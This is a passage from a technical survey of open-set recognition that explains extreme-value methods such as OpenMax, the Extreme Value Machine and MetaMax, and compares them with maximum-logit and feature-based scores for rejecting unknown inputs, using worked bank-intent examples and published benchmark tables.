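Scheirer, Rocha, Micheals and Boult brought the theorem into recognition in 2011 with meta-recognition, a check that runs after a recogniser and estimates whether its answer is wrong. Suppose a system compares a photograph with 1,000 people on file. At most one score belongs to the right person, so the other high scores show how high a wrong person can score by chance. Meta-recognition fits an extreme value distribution to those scores, leaving out the top one. A top score far above the fitted range is probably a true match, while one within the range suggests that the person is not on file. PyPI's *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library* describes the group's fitting software, which has separate functions for scores where high is good and where low is good.

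The 2014 paper that introduced compact abating probability also introduced the Weibull-calibrated SVM, or W-SVM. A class's own examples mostly get high SVM scores and other examples get low ones, so the uncertain cases lie where the two groups meet. For each class, the W-SVM therefore fits a Weibull to the lowest scores of the class's own examples and a reversed Weibull to the highest scores of the others. If a one-class SVM, trained only on examples of the class, accepts the input, the W-SVM multiplies the probability that the score is high enough for a member by the probability that it is too high for a non-member.

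The one-class step bounds the known region. A related method, the PI-SVM, fits only the scores of the class's own examples, and *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* explains how its known region can become unbounded. Far from the data, an RBF classifier's score approaches the bias b. If b lies within the range of scores used for the Weibull fit, an input at any distance has some probability of membership. Calibrating a score with extreme value theory does not bound the region if the score does not keep falling with distance.

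Rudd and colleagues' Extreme Value Machine applies the theorem during training and works directly with distances. For each training example x_i, it takes the nearest examples of other classes and halves their distances, which gives estimates of the margin, the distance to the midpoint between the classes. Margins cannot be negative and the smallest ones matter, so the theorem supports a Weibull here better than it does for largest distances. The probability that a new input x belongs with x_i is the probability that it lies inside the margin:

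Ψ_i(x) = exp(−(‖x − x_i‖ / λ_i)^κ_i)

Here λ_i is the scale and κ_i the shape of the fitted Weibull distribution. With λ_i at 2.5 and κ_i at 5, Ψ is 0.99 for a request at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2.5, and almost 0 at distance 4. The classifier takes the highest Ψ over all examples and rejects the input if that value is below a threshold. To save memory, it keeps only the examples needed to cover each class.

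Vignotto and Engelke's main criticism is that the margins depend on the gaps between known classes, which contain no information about unknown ones. Suppose lost card and check balance lie close together in feature space and transfer money lies far from both. The transfer examples then have wide margins, so the classifier can accept an unknown request far from them while rejecting one equally far from the lost-card examples.

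Their alternative ignores those gaps and uses the distances from a new input to all training examples, whatever their class. It checks whether the smallest distances could shrink to zero with more data. If the input lies where known examples occur, the chance that one lies within a small distance δ is proportional to δ^p, where p is the number of features, and the fitted shape parameter should be close to −1/p. For an unknown input, it is closer to 0. With two features the expected value for a known input is −0.5, which is easy to tell from 0, but with 768 features it is −0.0013, so the test is hard to apply directly to the outputs of large networks.

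### How OpenMax works

OpenMax, introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applies extreme value fitting to a trained neural network. It replaces the final softmax step and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It measures distance between activation vectors, each of which lists the logits for all classes.

Bendale and Boult chose activation vectors because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also gives high logits for other sharks and large fish, and low ones for baseballs. A fooling image has a high logit for its target class but not the usual pattern of logits for related classes, so its vector lies far from the typical vector for that class. The target class's logit alone would not reveal this, since it can be very high for a fooling image. Softmax probabilities are also unsuitable, because the normalisation changes their distribution.

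OpenMax prepares each class once. It passes the class's training examples through the network, keeps those classified correctly, and averages their activation vectors to get the class mean μ_j. It then computes the distance of each kept example from μ_j and fits a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. According to the documentation Bendale and Boult released with their code, the network correctly classified 1,224 of the 1,300 training images in one ImageNet class, so the fit used the outermost 1.6%. The network processes ten crops of every image, and each crop position has its own mean and Weibull for each class, so 1,000 classes require 10,000 fits of 20 points each.

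The fitted curve gives class j an outlier probability for any distance d beyond a shift τ_j:

W_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j) / λ_j)^κ_j)

W_j is 0 for distances below τ_j. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020) interprets W_j as the probability that the largest distance in the class is smaller than the new input's distance.

The outlier probability differs from the probability that the input is unknown. In the class with 1,224 correct images, a distance in the middle of the outermost 20 gets an outlier probability of about 0.5, even though about 10 known images lie beyond it. An image at that distance is probably known if unknown images are rare and probably unknown if they are common. The training distances contain no information about how common they are.

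For a single class, the Weibull also leaves the order of inputs unchanged, because W_j rises steadily with distance. With τ at 4, λ at 2 and κ at 2, rejecting inputs with an outlier probability above 0.5 is the same as rejecting those more than 5.67 from the mean. The fit puts distances from different classes on a common scale. Bendale and Boult wanted this because activation vectors are spread much more widely in some classes than in others, so a single distance threshold would not suit them all.

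When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top α of them. Each logit v_i is multiplied by

ω_i = 1 − r_i W_i

where r_i is a rank weight, which is largest for the top class and falls in equal steps. The amounts removed from the logits go to an extra class, the unknown:

v_0 = Σ v_i (1 − ω_i)

The total of the logits therefore stays the same. A softmax over the revised logits and v_0 gives the final probabilities.

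The bank's customer types "can my daughter have a card too?", which matches none of the three intents. If the logits are 8 for lost card, 3 for check balance and 1 for transfer money, softmax gives lost card a probability of 0.99.

Let the class means be (14, 2, 0) for lost card and (2, 6, −1) for check balance. The request lies 6.16 from the first and 7 from the second. With the Weibull settings above for both classes, the outlier probabilities are about 0.7 and 0.9. OpenMax revises the scores of the top two classes, with rank weights of 1 and 0.5.

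| | Lost card | Check balance | Transfer money | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 8 | 3 | 1 | none |
| Outlier probability | 0.7 | 0.9 | not used | |
| Rank weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Multiplier ω | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1 | |
| Revised logit | 2.40 | 1.65 | 1 | 5.60 + 1.35 = 6.95 |
| Final probability | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The system rejects the request because the unknown class has the highest probability. It also rejects an input if the highest probability is below a threshold ε. Bendale and Boult kept this second test because some unknown images lie close to a class mean but give weak logits, so a test based on distance alone would accept them.

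The rank weights matter a lot in this example. The paper numbers the ranks from 1 and sets the weight to (α − i)/α, which gives 0.5 and 0 when α is 2, whereas starting the ranks at 0 gives 1 and 0.5. With weights of 0.5 and 0, the unknown class gets a logit of 2.8 against 5.2 for lost card, and the system accepts the request as lost card, with a probability of 0.82. When α is 10, the top class has a weight of 0.9 or 1, so the numbering makes less difference.

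### An apparent error in the printed formula

The formula for the multiplier in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* differs from the one above. It reads

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × exp(−(‖x − τ_i‖ / λ_i)^κ_i)

The exponential is one minus the Weibull probability. It is close to 1 near the class mean and close to 0 far from it, so the printed formula removes most of the top logit for an input near the mean and keeps it for a distant one. The formula also subtracts the shift τ from the input x, although the accompanying text describes a distance between x and the class mean.

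The table shows the consequences for the bank. It keeps the rank weights of 1 and 0.5, uses distances from the class means, and changes only which probability is used in the multiplier.

| Probability in the multiplier | Typical lost-card request, logits (14, 2, 0) | "Can my daughter have a card too?", logits (8, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Printed form, exp(−...) | Unknown, 1.00 | Lost card, 0.89 |
| Weibull probability, 1 − exp(−...) | Lost card, 1.00 | Unknown, 0.98 |

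As printed, the formula rejects the most typical request and accepts the unusual one. Bendale and Boult clearly intended the opposite, since they describe the core of the method as a Weibull cumulative probability, which rises with distance.

Later papers repeat the formula. In *MetaMax*, a successor to OpenMax, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) describe using the Weibull cumulative distribution but print the same exponential. In *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) write that outliers should get a small multiplier, but equate the Weibull cumulative distribution with the exponential. The Extreme Value Machine correctly uses the same expression as a probability of membership. The software library PyTorch-OOD is further evidence for the rising form. Its *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch* states that its version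 uses the logit of the unknown class as the outlier score, which makes sense only if that logit grows with distance.

### What the theorem about OpenMax proves

Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on OpenMax's unknown probability limits open space risk in the space of activation vectors. As the Weibull probability rises with distance from the class mean, the probability of membership falls, so the earlier theorems on compact abating probability apply.

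The proof would still hold if the Weibull fit were replaced by any other function that rises towards 1 with distance, even one drawn by hand. The theorem therefore does not show that extreme value theory puts the edge in the right place. It also leaves open how many different inputs the network maps to activation vectors inside the accepted region, a difficulty the previous section described for networks in general.

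The proof also doesn't account for negative logits. Suppose an input has logits of 10 for lost card, −40 for check balance and −50 for transfer money. It is far from both class means, so both outlier probabilities are practically 1. The multipliers are 0 and 0.5, and the revised logits are 0, −20 and −50. The unknown class receives 10 from lost card and −20 from check balance, for a total of −10, so lost card wins with a probability above 0.99. Multiplying all three logits by 100 moves the input a hundred times farther out and gives the same answer, so the region labelled as lost card has no limit in that direction. This cannot happen in the example if no logit is negative, because the unknown class then receives at least the full top logit from a distant input. The theorem therefore needs a condition such as non-negative logits.

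### The ImageNet test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, which classified about 57% of images correctly across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Later networks are far more accurate, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, but they made OpenMax the standard baseline for deep networks.

The test set had 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 came from the 1,000 known classes and 15,000 from about 360 classes that the ImageNet competition had used in 2010 and dropped by 2012. The other 15,000 were computer-generated fooling images, 15 for each known class.

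OpenMax classified 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the network without rejection, a gain of 12.3 points. The second comparison is generous to OpenMax, as it was to Nearest Non-Outlier. The network without rejection was right on 57.1% of the known images, which is about 36% of the whole test set, while OpenMax was right on about 48% of the whole set. The net gain is equal to a third of the number of images that the system should have rejected.

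Bendale and Boult also trained a 1-vs-set machine on the same activation vectors. It reached an F-measure of 0.407, against 0.595 for OpenMax. This is weak evidence for the extreme value part of OpenMax because the two methods differ in much else, with the 1-vs-set machine starting from linear SVMs while OpenMax keeps the network's own logits. It would have been more informative to compare OpenMax with a plain distance limit for each class, such as the distance within which 99% of its training examples fall.

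Half of the images that OpenMax was supposed to reject were fooling images, and Bendale and Boult report that it was much better at rejecting those than real photographs of unknown classes. The overall gain therefore overstates how well the method handles new kinds of objects.

The rejected images from known classes included many that the network had misclassified anyway, especially those with several objects. One photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, also showed a jeep. OpenMax rejected the agama class for the whole picture and gave jeep a probability of only 0.26, but it accepted each class when Bendale and Boult cropped the picture to that object.

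### Near unknowns and tuning

OpenMax rejects inputs that lie far from a class mean, so it does badly on unknown classes that resemble known ones. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that it will probably not reject classes that are "only fine-grained variants" of known ones. Their example is a subway train, a class in the 2010 competition but not the 2012 one. Softmax mislabelled it as a streetcar with a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax raised that probability to 0.64.

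OpenMax can also make correct answers wrong. Softmax identified a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with a probability of 0.999, but OpenMax rejected it as unknown. OpenMax also relabeled a correctly identified police van as an ambulance. The bank customer's request to raise a transfer limit presents the same problem as the subway train. If the request's activation vector looks like that of an ordinary transfer request, no choice of Weibull distribution will help.

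Three settings control how much OpenMax rejects: the number of distances in the Weibull fit (the tail size), the number of classes it revises (α), and the threshold ε. A larger tail includes distances closer to the mean, so the outlier probability begins to rise earlier and the system rejects more inputs, both known and unknown. Bendale and Boult found that larger tails kept improving the rejection of unknown and fooling images, but beyond a tail size of 20, the wrongly rejected known images outweighed the gain. The best α was 10, and higher values made almost no difference because the lower-ranked logits are small.

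Bendale and Boult suggest choosing the settings with a search over training images "plus a sampling of open set images", which weakens the claim that the edge comes from known examples alone. They say the search is meant only to set the overall scale, since nobody can tune a threshold to every possible unknown. But the tail size determines where the edge lies, and the best tail size depends on which unknown images are in the sample. With different unknown images, the search might have chosen a tail size of 10 or 40.

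The chosen values have nevertheless spread to other problems. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021), which identifies radio transmitters from their signals, also uses a tail of 20 distances, and PyTorch-OOD defaults to a tail of 25 and an α of 10. A tail of 20 covers a small fraction of the images in an ImageNet class but would cover a fifth of an intent with 100 example sentences.

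Rudd and colleagues tune the threshold of the Extreme Value Machine on held-out training classes rather than outside data, as in Nearest Non-Outlier. The threshold therefore depends on how similar those classes are to the rest. Vignotto and Engelke prefer to set the threshold so that it wrongly rejects a fixed share of known inputs, since that share can be estimated from known examples alone.

### Successors to OpenMax

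*Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017), or G-OpenMax, keeps the Weibull step but also trains the network on artificial unknown examples from a generative model. Yoshihashi and colleagues object that this works only for handwritten characters, since natural images were too hard to generate with the models available in 2018.

Their own method, CROSR, changes the space in which OpenMax measures distance. A network trained only to separate known classes may discard information that would reveal an unknown one. CROSR therefore also trains the network to reconstruct its input, and joins the compressed representation used for reconstruction to the activation vector before computing distances. The added training did not noticeably reduce accuracy on known classes. On five datasets, one of them text, CROSR beat earlier deep open-set classifiers for most combinations of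 known and unknown data.

MetaMax drops the class means and distances. For each class j, Lyu and colleagues take the activation vectors of its training examples, pool the logits of all the other classes, and fit the Weibull to the highest of these. The fit describes how high the wrong classes' logits normally get when the right answer is j. For a new input, MetaMax leaves the top logit unchanged and moves part of the other high logits to the unknown class.

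They tested it on four image collections. Three had six known and four unknown classes, and the fourth, TinyImageNet, had 20 known classes out of 200. The strongest comparison is OpenGAN, a method that learns from generated examples of unknown inputs. The figures are AUROC values in per cent, from Lyu and colleagues.

| Method | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
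| G-OpenMax | 98.4 | 89.6 | 67.5 | 58.0 |
| CROSR | 99.1 | 89.9 | 88.3 | 58.9 |
| MetaMax | 99.7 | 97.7 | 93.8 | 84.6 |
| OpenGAN | 99.9 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 90.7 |

On all four collections, MetaMax performs much better than the two methods that extend OpenMax but worse than OpenGAN. Lyu and colleagues report that MetaMax had a higher F1 score than OpenMax itself on each network they tried.

Two features of MetaMax make it doubtful that the extreme value fit explains these results. The number of logits used for the fit hardly matters, since changing it from 2 to 30 on CIFAR-10 altered the F1 score by less than 0.001. MetaMax also cannot reject an input with one dominant logit. For the customer with logits of 8, 3 and 1, the unknown class can receive at most 3 + 1 = 4, while the lost card class keeps its 8, so MetaMax accepts the request that OpenMax rejected.

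PostMax, a more recent method, keeps extreme value theory but drops the class means and the extra class. It divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, then uses a generalised Pareto distribution (the family that the companion theorem gives for values above a high threshold) to turn the result into a probability that the input is known. Its developers reported significant gains over several simpler scores, including the largest softmax probability and the largest logit, on large networks trained on ImageNet.

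They also set each method's threshold beforehand, using known images and a stand-in set of unknown ones, and then measured accuracy at that threshold on different unknown images. The result still depends on how closely the stand-in images resemble the unknown inputs that arrive later.

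## The case that a better classifier already separates the unknown

OpenMax corrects the outputs of a trained network, but in the third view, networks reject unknown inputs poorly mostly because of how researchers trained them. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary image classifier more carefully and rejected images whose largest logit was low. This procedure beat the specialised methods of the time on four of the six standard tests.

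### Five familiarity scores

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls the number used to rank inputs for rejection a familiarity score. Five such scores are common in work on OOD detection. In the formulas, x is the feature vector from the network's last hidden layer and z_k is the logit for class k.

| Score | Formula | Assumption about unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|
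| Maximum softmax probability | max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) | The classifier wavers between known classes |
| Maximum logit | max_k z_k | No known class gets strong evidence |
| Energy | log Σ_j exp(z_j) | The known classes get little evidence between them |
| Mahalanobis distance | −min_k (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k) | The features lie far from every class mean |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | −‖x − x_(m)‖ | The features lie far from the training examples themselves |

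The Mahalanobis score measures distance from the class mean μ_k in units of the data's typical spread. The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Using one Σ for all classes assumes that every class forms a cloud of the same shape. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the m-th closest training vector x_(m). It makes no assumption about shape, but it does assume that a given distance means the same in crowded and sparse parts of feature space.

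The first three scores are closely related, because the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability is the maximum logit minus the energy. With K classes, the energy is at least the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log K, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. *Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option* (2022), a study of network traffic, presents the energy score as a simple improvement on softmax.

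Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, and gives three photographs the logits below, in that order.

| Photograph | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 9, 4, 2 | 0.99 | 9 | 9.01 |
| A cat beside a dog | 9, 9, 2 | 0.50 | 9 | 9.69 |
| A ship (unknown) | 5, 0, −2 | 0.99 | 5 | 5.01 |

Softmax ranks the ship level with the cat and well above the photograph of both animals, while the maximum logit and the energy rank the ship last. Softmax keeps the order of the classes within one image but changes the order of the images, which is what matters for rejection. When many classes resemble one another, softmax spreads the probability for a familiar photograph over several of them. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore recommends the maximum logit for large sets of classes. Earlier tests used too few classes to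 show the difference.

Scoring images by their maximum logit assumes that raw logits are comparable between images. The usual training loss does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits leaves the softmax output unchanged. In practice the comparison works because training starts from small weights and penalises large ones, which keeps the weights for each feature centred near zero.

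### Accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones

In tests by Vaze and colleagues, classifiers that were more accurate on the known classes also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones. One might expect the opposite, because a very accurate classifier could have fitted its features too closely to the known classes. They trained a small network on the standard image collections, each with five different splits into known and unknown classes, using ordinary training with the softmax score and two versions of a specialised method called ARPL. ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything outside that class, and scores an image by its distance from these points. Across data sets and methods, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

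Much of that figure may come from differences between the collections. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unknown digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects, so pooling the collections would produce a correlation even if better training did not improve rejection. Runs on TinyImageNet alone are better evidence, because the network and the images stayed the same and only the training changed.

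| Training on TinyImageNet | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, softmax score | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, maximum logit score | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 passes, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| 200 passes, stronger image distortions in training | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 passes, warm-up and label smoothing added | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five such networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

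The correlation between accuracy and AUROC over the series was 0.93. Replacing softmax with the maximum logit gained less than a point on the first network, while better training gained more than 13. Accuracy does not fully explain AUROC, though. A network trained for 600 passes with warm-up had an accuracy of 82.5 and an AUROC of 78.4. The last change was to add label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly below full certainty, and it raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6.

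Vaze and colleagues compared networks of very different designs, all classifying the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correlation between accuracy on those classes and the ability to reject unknown images was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 in both cases. The clearest exception was a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It rejected unknown images better than its accuracy predicted, but it had already seen the supposedly unknown classes in an earlier stage of training.

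They justify the link by way of calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it assigns probability p, a share p gets the right label:

P(predicted class = true class | confidence = p) = p

With unlimited data, the usual loss is lowest for a calibrated classifier. A classifier with fewer errors should therefore also be better calibrated, and its low confidence should mark the images it is likely to get wrong. If images from unknown classes are among those, low confidence will identify them too. But calibration does not guarantee that they are, because it is an average over images from the known classes. A perfectly calibrated cat-and-dog classifier can give every aeroplane a 0.99 probability of being a cat.

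### The maximum logit against specialised methods

Vaze and colleagues then applied the improved training to the ordinary classifier on every standard collection and compared it with published results. OpenHybrid, one of the methods compared, trains the classifier together with a model of how common each feature vector is. ARPL + CS adds artificial "confusing" examples to ARPL. In the CIFAR + 50 column, the network learns four classes from CIFAR-10 and must reject 50 classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. All figures are AUROC in per cent.

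| Method | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR + 50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, as first published | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| OpenHybrid | 99.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 79.3 |
| ARPL + CS | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 95.1 | 78.2 |
| ARPL + CS, improved training | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 96.7 | 82.5 |
| Softmax, improved training | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
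| Maximum logit, improved training | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 96.5 | 83.0 |

The first row is the baseline that most earlier papers claimed to beat. Vaze and colleagues traced its figures to networks that had passed through the training data only 30 times. Much of the reported progress in open-set recognition was therefore measured against an undertrained classifier. With improved training for both, ARPL + CS and the maximum logit differed by 0.03 points on average over the six tests.

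The maximum logit does better than CROSR, a successor to OpenMax, on all four collections in the previous section's table, and by 24 points on TinyImageNet. MetaMax, another successor, leads the maximum logit by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. The comparison is loose because the training runs differ, but it adds to the doubts about MetaMax's extreme value fit.

The maximum logit helped most on CIFAR-10, where it beat softmax by 3.5 points with the same training. Vaze and colleagues attribute this to the length of the feature vector, with which the logits grow, as in the bank example. For an image of class c, the training loss is

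−z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

When the network ranks the right class first, lengthening the feature vector lowers the cross-entropy loss. When it favours a wrong class, lengthening the vector raises the loss, so training keeps the vectors of difficult images short. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, the vectors of known images grew much longer during training than those of unknown images, which ended up near the centre of feature space with the difficult ones. Softmax removes much of the information about length. A score based on length alone also separated known from unknown images remarkably well.

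### Easy and hard unknown classes

In the standard collections, a network may reject an image for reasons other than its class. A network trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, for example, may reject a photograph of a porcupine because of the photograph's colours or background. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, choosing the unknown classes by how much they resemble the known ones.

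The ImageNet split keeps the usual 1,000 classes as known and takes the unknown ones from a larger version of the dataset with about 11,000. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree, in which "elephant" is a kind of mammal and "mammal" a kind of vertebrate. The distance between two classes is the number of steps along the tree from one to the other. The sum of a new class's distances to all the known classes determines whether it is picked as one of 1,000 easy or 1,000 hard unknown classes. The bird split uses 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. A hard unknown species shares most of its attributes with some known species. Collections of aircraft and cars have similar splits.

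| Collection | Known classes | Accuracy, maximum logit network | Maximum logit, AUROC easy / hard | ARPL with improved training, AUROC easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 86.2 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 83.5 / 75.5 |
| Aircraft | 50 | not shown | 90.7 / 82.3 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.8 | 78.7 / 72.8 | 79.3 / 74.0 |

The maximum logit is better on birds and aircraft and slightly worse on ImageNet, so the benchmark supports the claim that specialised training adds little. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a good classifier already separates the unknown, because an AUROC of 72.8 means that the score puts more than a quarter of all pairs of one known and one unknown example in the wrong order.

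Performance depended far more on how closely the unknown classes resembled the known ones than on how many unknown classes there were. Moving from the easy to the hard ImageNet split lowered performance by 5 to 6 points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered it by about 0.6. This confirms the earlier objection to the openness formula. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the hard cases, in which a network confidently mistakes an unknown class for the known class it resembles.

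Some of the errors on ImageNet may come from mislabelled test images. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the unknown splits overlap by more than 40% with the 1,000 known classes. Suppose 40% of the "unknown" images in the hard split really show known classes and score like other known images. Those images would have an AUROC of 50%, so the other 60% would need an AUROC of about 88% to produce the reported 72.8%. The true overlap in the hard split may differ, so this is only a rough estimate of how much mislabelled test data can lower the score.

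### Missing familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis is one explanation for why low logits reveal unknown images. It holds that a network learns detectors for patterns that help classify the known classes. An unknown object activates fewer of these detectors, so its logits are low. If so, the score reflects the absence of familiar patterns and does not directly detect new ones.

The first evidence is the number of features an image activates. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes raise about 10 features above a fixed level, while images of the other four raise about 6.

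A second test used photographs with each object outlined. The researchers trained a network on eight classes, including birds, boats and dogs, and treated seven others, including cats and cars, as unknown. To find which features depended on the object and which on the background, they blurred the object in photographs of known classes and compared the feature vectors before and after. They then took the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit and compared each feature's contribution to that logit with its usual contribution for the predicted class. The missing object features with positive weights had lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that normally stay low when the object is present, and so have negative weights, accounted for another 1.1, and all the others for about 0.2. Across all 857 unknown images, the object features with positive weights explained nearly all the variation in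 the score.

If the hypothesis is right, a score that concentrates on the features relevant to each class should beat the Mahalanobis score, which weights features by how much they vary across all training images. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 88 for the maximum logit against 60 for Mahalanobis, and on the hard ImageNet split it was 73 against 52. Hiding part of a known object should also make it look unknown. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 67 to 54, close to chance.

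Their last prediction was that training on more classes would help a network detect unknown ones. With ten known and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100, a network trained only on the known ones reached an AUROC of 76. Training on the remaining 80 classes as well raised it to 89, although the score still used only the ten known logits. Extra classes lead a network to learn more specific features, so fewer features respond to an unknown object. This result supports only a weaker form of the third view, because the better classifier's advantage came from labelled examples outside the known classes.

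If the hypothesis is correct, a photograph of a dog beside an unfamiliar animal keeps a high logit for dog, so the other animal goes undetected. The hypothesis would also help explain Vaze and colleagues' finding. Better training makes features more specific to the known classes, which helps more in recognising a porcupine as unknown than in recognising a bird that differs from a known species only in the colour of its feet.

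### What the last layer discards

A logit is a weighted sum of features, so different feature vectors can produce the same logits. ResNet-50, a common network, turns an image into 2,048 features and then into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. *ViM* (2022) describes images altered drastically in those directions, which no longer resemble any known class but still receive a confident label. The paper's score adds a "virtual" logit based on how far the feature vector lies from the region that known images normally occupy.

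Rabinowitz and colleagues extend this with their attenuation hypothesis, that training gives each class small weights on the features that matter only for other classes. This keeps the known classes apart, but it also removes information about unknown inputs, which may activate those features in unusual ways. They therefore argue that a score should use the features both before and after the weights reduce them.

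Suppose a classifier uses two features, with weights of 1 and 0.05 for the truck class. The average truck has the features (4, 1), so its logit is 4 × 1 + 1 × 0.05 = 4.05. An unknown object with the features (4, 9) gets 4.45, so the maximum logit ranks it above the average truck.

COSTARR, their method, multiplies each feature by its weight, which gives (4, 0.05) for the average truck and (4, 0.45) for the unknown object. It joins each of these lists to the original features and measures the angle between the new input's list and the average for the predicted class. The final score is

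s(x) = λ × ½ (1 + cos θ)

where θ is the angle and λ is the maximum logit, rescaled so that the logits of correctly classified training images run from 0 to 1. If those logits run from 0 to 10, λ is 0.405 for the truck and 0.445 for the unknown object. The cosine is 1 for the truck and 0.67 for the unknown object, so the scores are 0.41 and 0.37, and the truck now ranks first. In one real class, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently mistook for them, while the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

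The method needs no further training. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on five networks trained for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They followed PostMax's test procedure, which sets each threshold beforehand on separate images. The table gives results in per cent for ResNet-50 and Hiera-H, a recent and much larger network. The unknown images are plants from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, and images from NINCO, a dataset designed to contain no ImageNet classes.

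| Method | ResNet-50, plants | ResNet-50, NINCO | Hiera-H, plants | Hiera-H, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 70.5 | 64.1 | 79.6 | 72.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.5 | 67.5 | 82.2 | 74.4 |
| PostMax | 76.2 | 62.3 | 87.0 | 75.8 |
| COSTARR | 80.4 | 69.3 | 87.9 | 78.8 |

Stronger networks do better with every score, as the third view predicts, although part of the gain must come from their higher accuracy on known classes, which this measure includes. Plain softmax beat SCALE and NNGuide, two leading methods from a public ranking of OOD detectors, in 39 of 40 comparisons. But COSTARR beat softmax in all 20 comparisons between them, by 2 to 7 points, and the margin was no smaller for the strongest networks. A good classifier is therefore a strong baseline, but softmax and the maximum logit both leave some of the information in its features unused.

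Softmax also beat the maximum logit in 18 of 20 comparisons, the reverse of Vaze and colleagues' result. The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference. Vaze and colleagues had already found that the maximum logit gave a better AUROC, while softmax did better on a measure that also counts errors among the known classes. Softmax gives low scores to images that the network confuses with other known classes, so it rejects some misclassified images that the maximum logit accepts. Which score is better depends on whether rejecting a misclassified image from a known class counts as a success.

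The evidence for the attenuation hypothesis is weaker than the evidence for the method. With ResNet-50, dropping the unreduced features lowered a combined measure of rejection and accuracy on the plants from 77 to 43. With Hiera-H, the versions with only one kind of feature scored 85.3 and 85.4, against 85.6 for both. For a strong network, comparing an image with its class average seems to matter much more than the mixture of features. Interpreting the score as a probability also requires treating a rescaled logit as the probability of a class, and the rescaling does not ensure that it is one.

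Not all networks give unknown images short feature vectors. PostMax's division by the vector's length helps only if unknown images have longer vectors than known ones, but Vaze and colleagues had found that they have shorter ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern across classes and networks. These findings weaken vector length as a general explanation, even if it fits the small networks for which Vaze and colleagues proposed it.

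### The objection that these scores measure something else

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues reject the use of a classifier's features or logits to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. Training a network to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently label a dog a truck if some of their features match.

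In one experiment, a network learned to separate the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 with 95% accuracy. When it processed photographs of dogs, their feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 54, barely above chance. Classifying the three known classes accurately had not required any feature that separates dogs from cats.

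To find out how much of the difficulty lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on known and unknown images together, using the features of a network trained on ImageNet. Even though this "oracle" had seen unknown images in training, which a real detector never does, it could not fully separate the harder sets of them from the known images. Li and colleagues call the gap below a perfect AUROC irreducible error, because no score computed from those features could close it. The gap was still over 5 points for a very large network pretrained on internet images.

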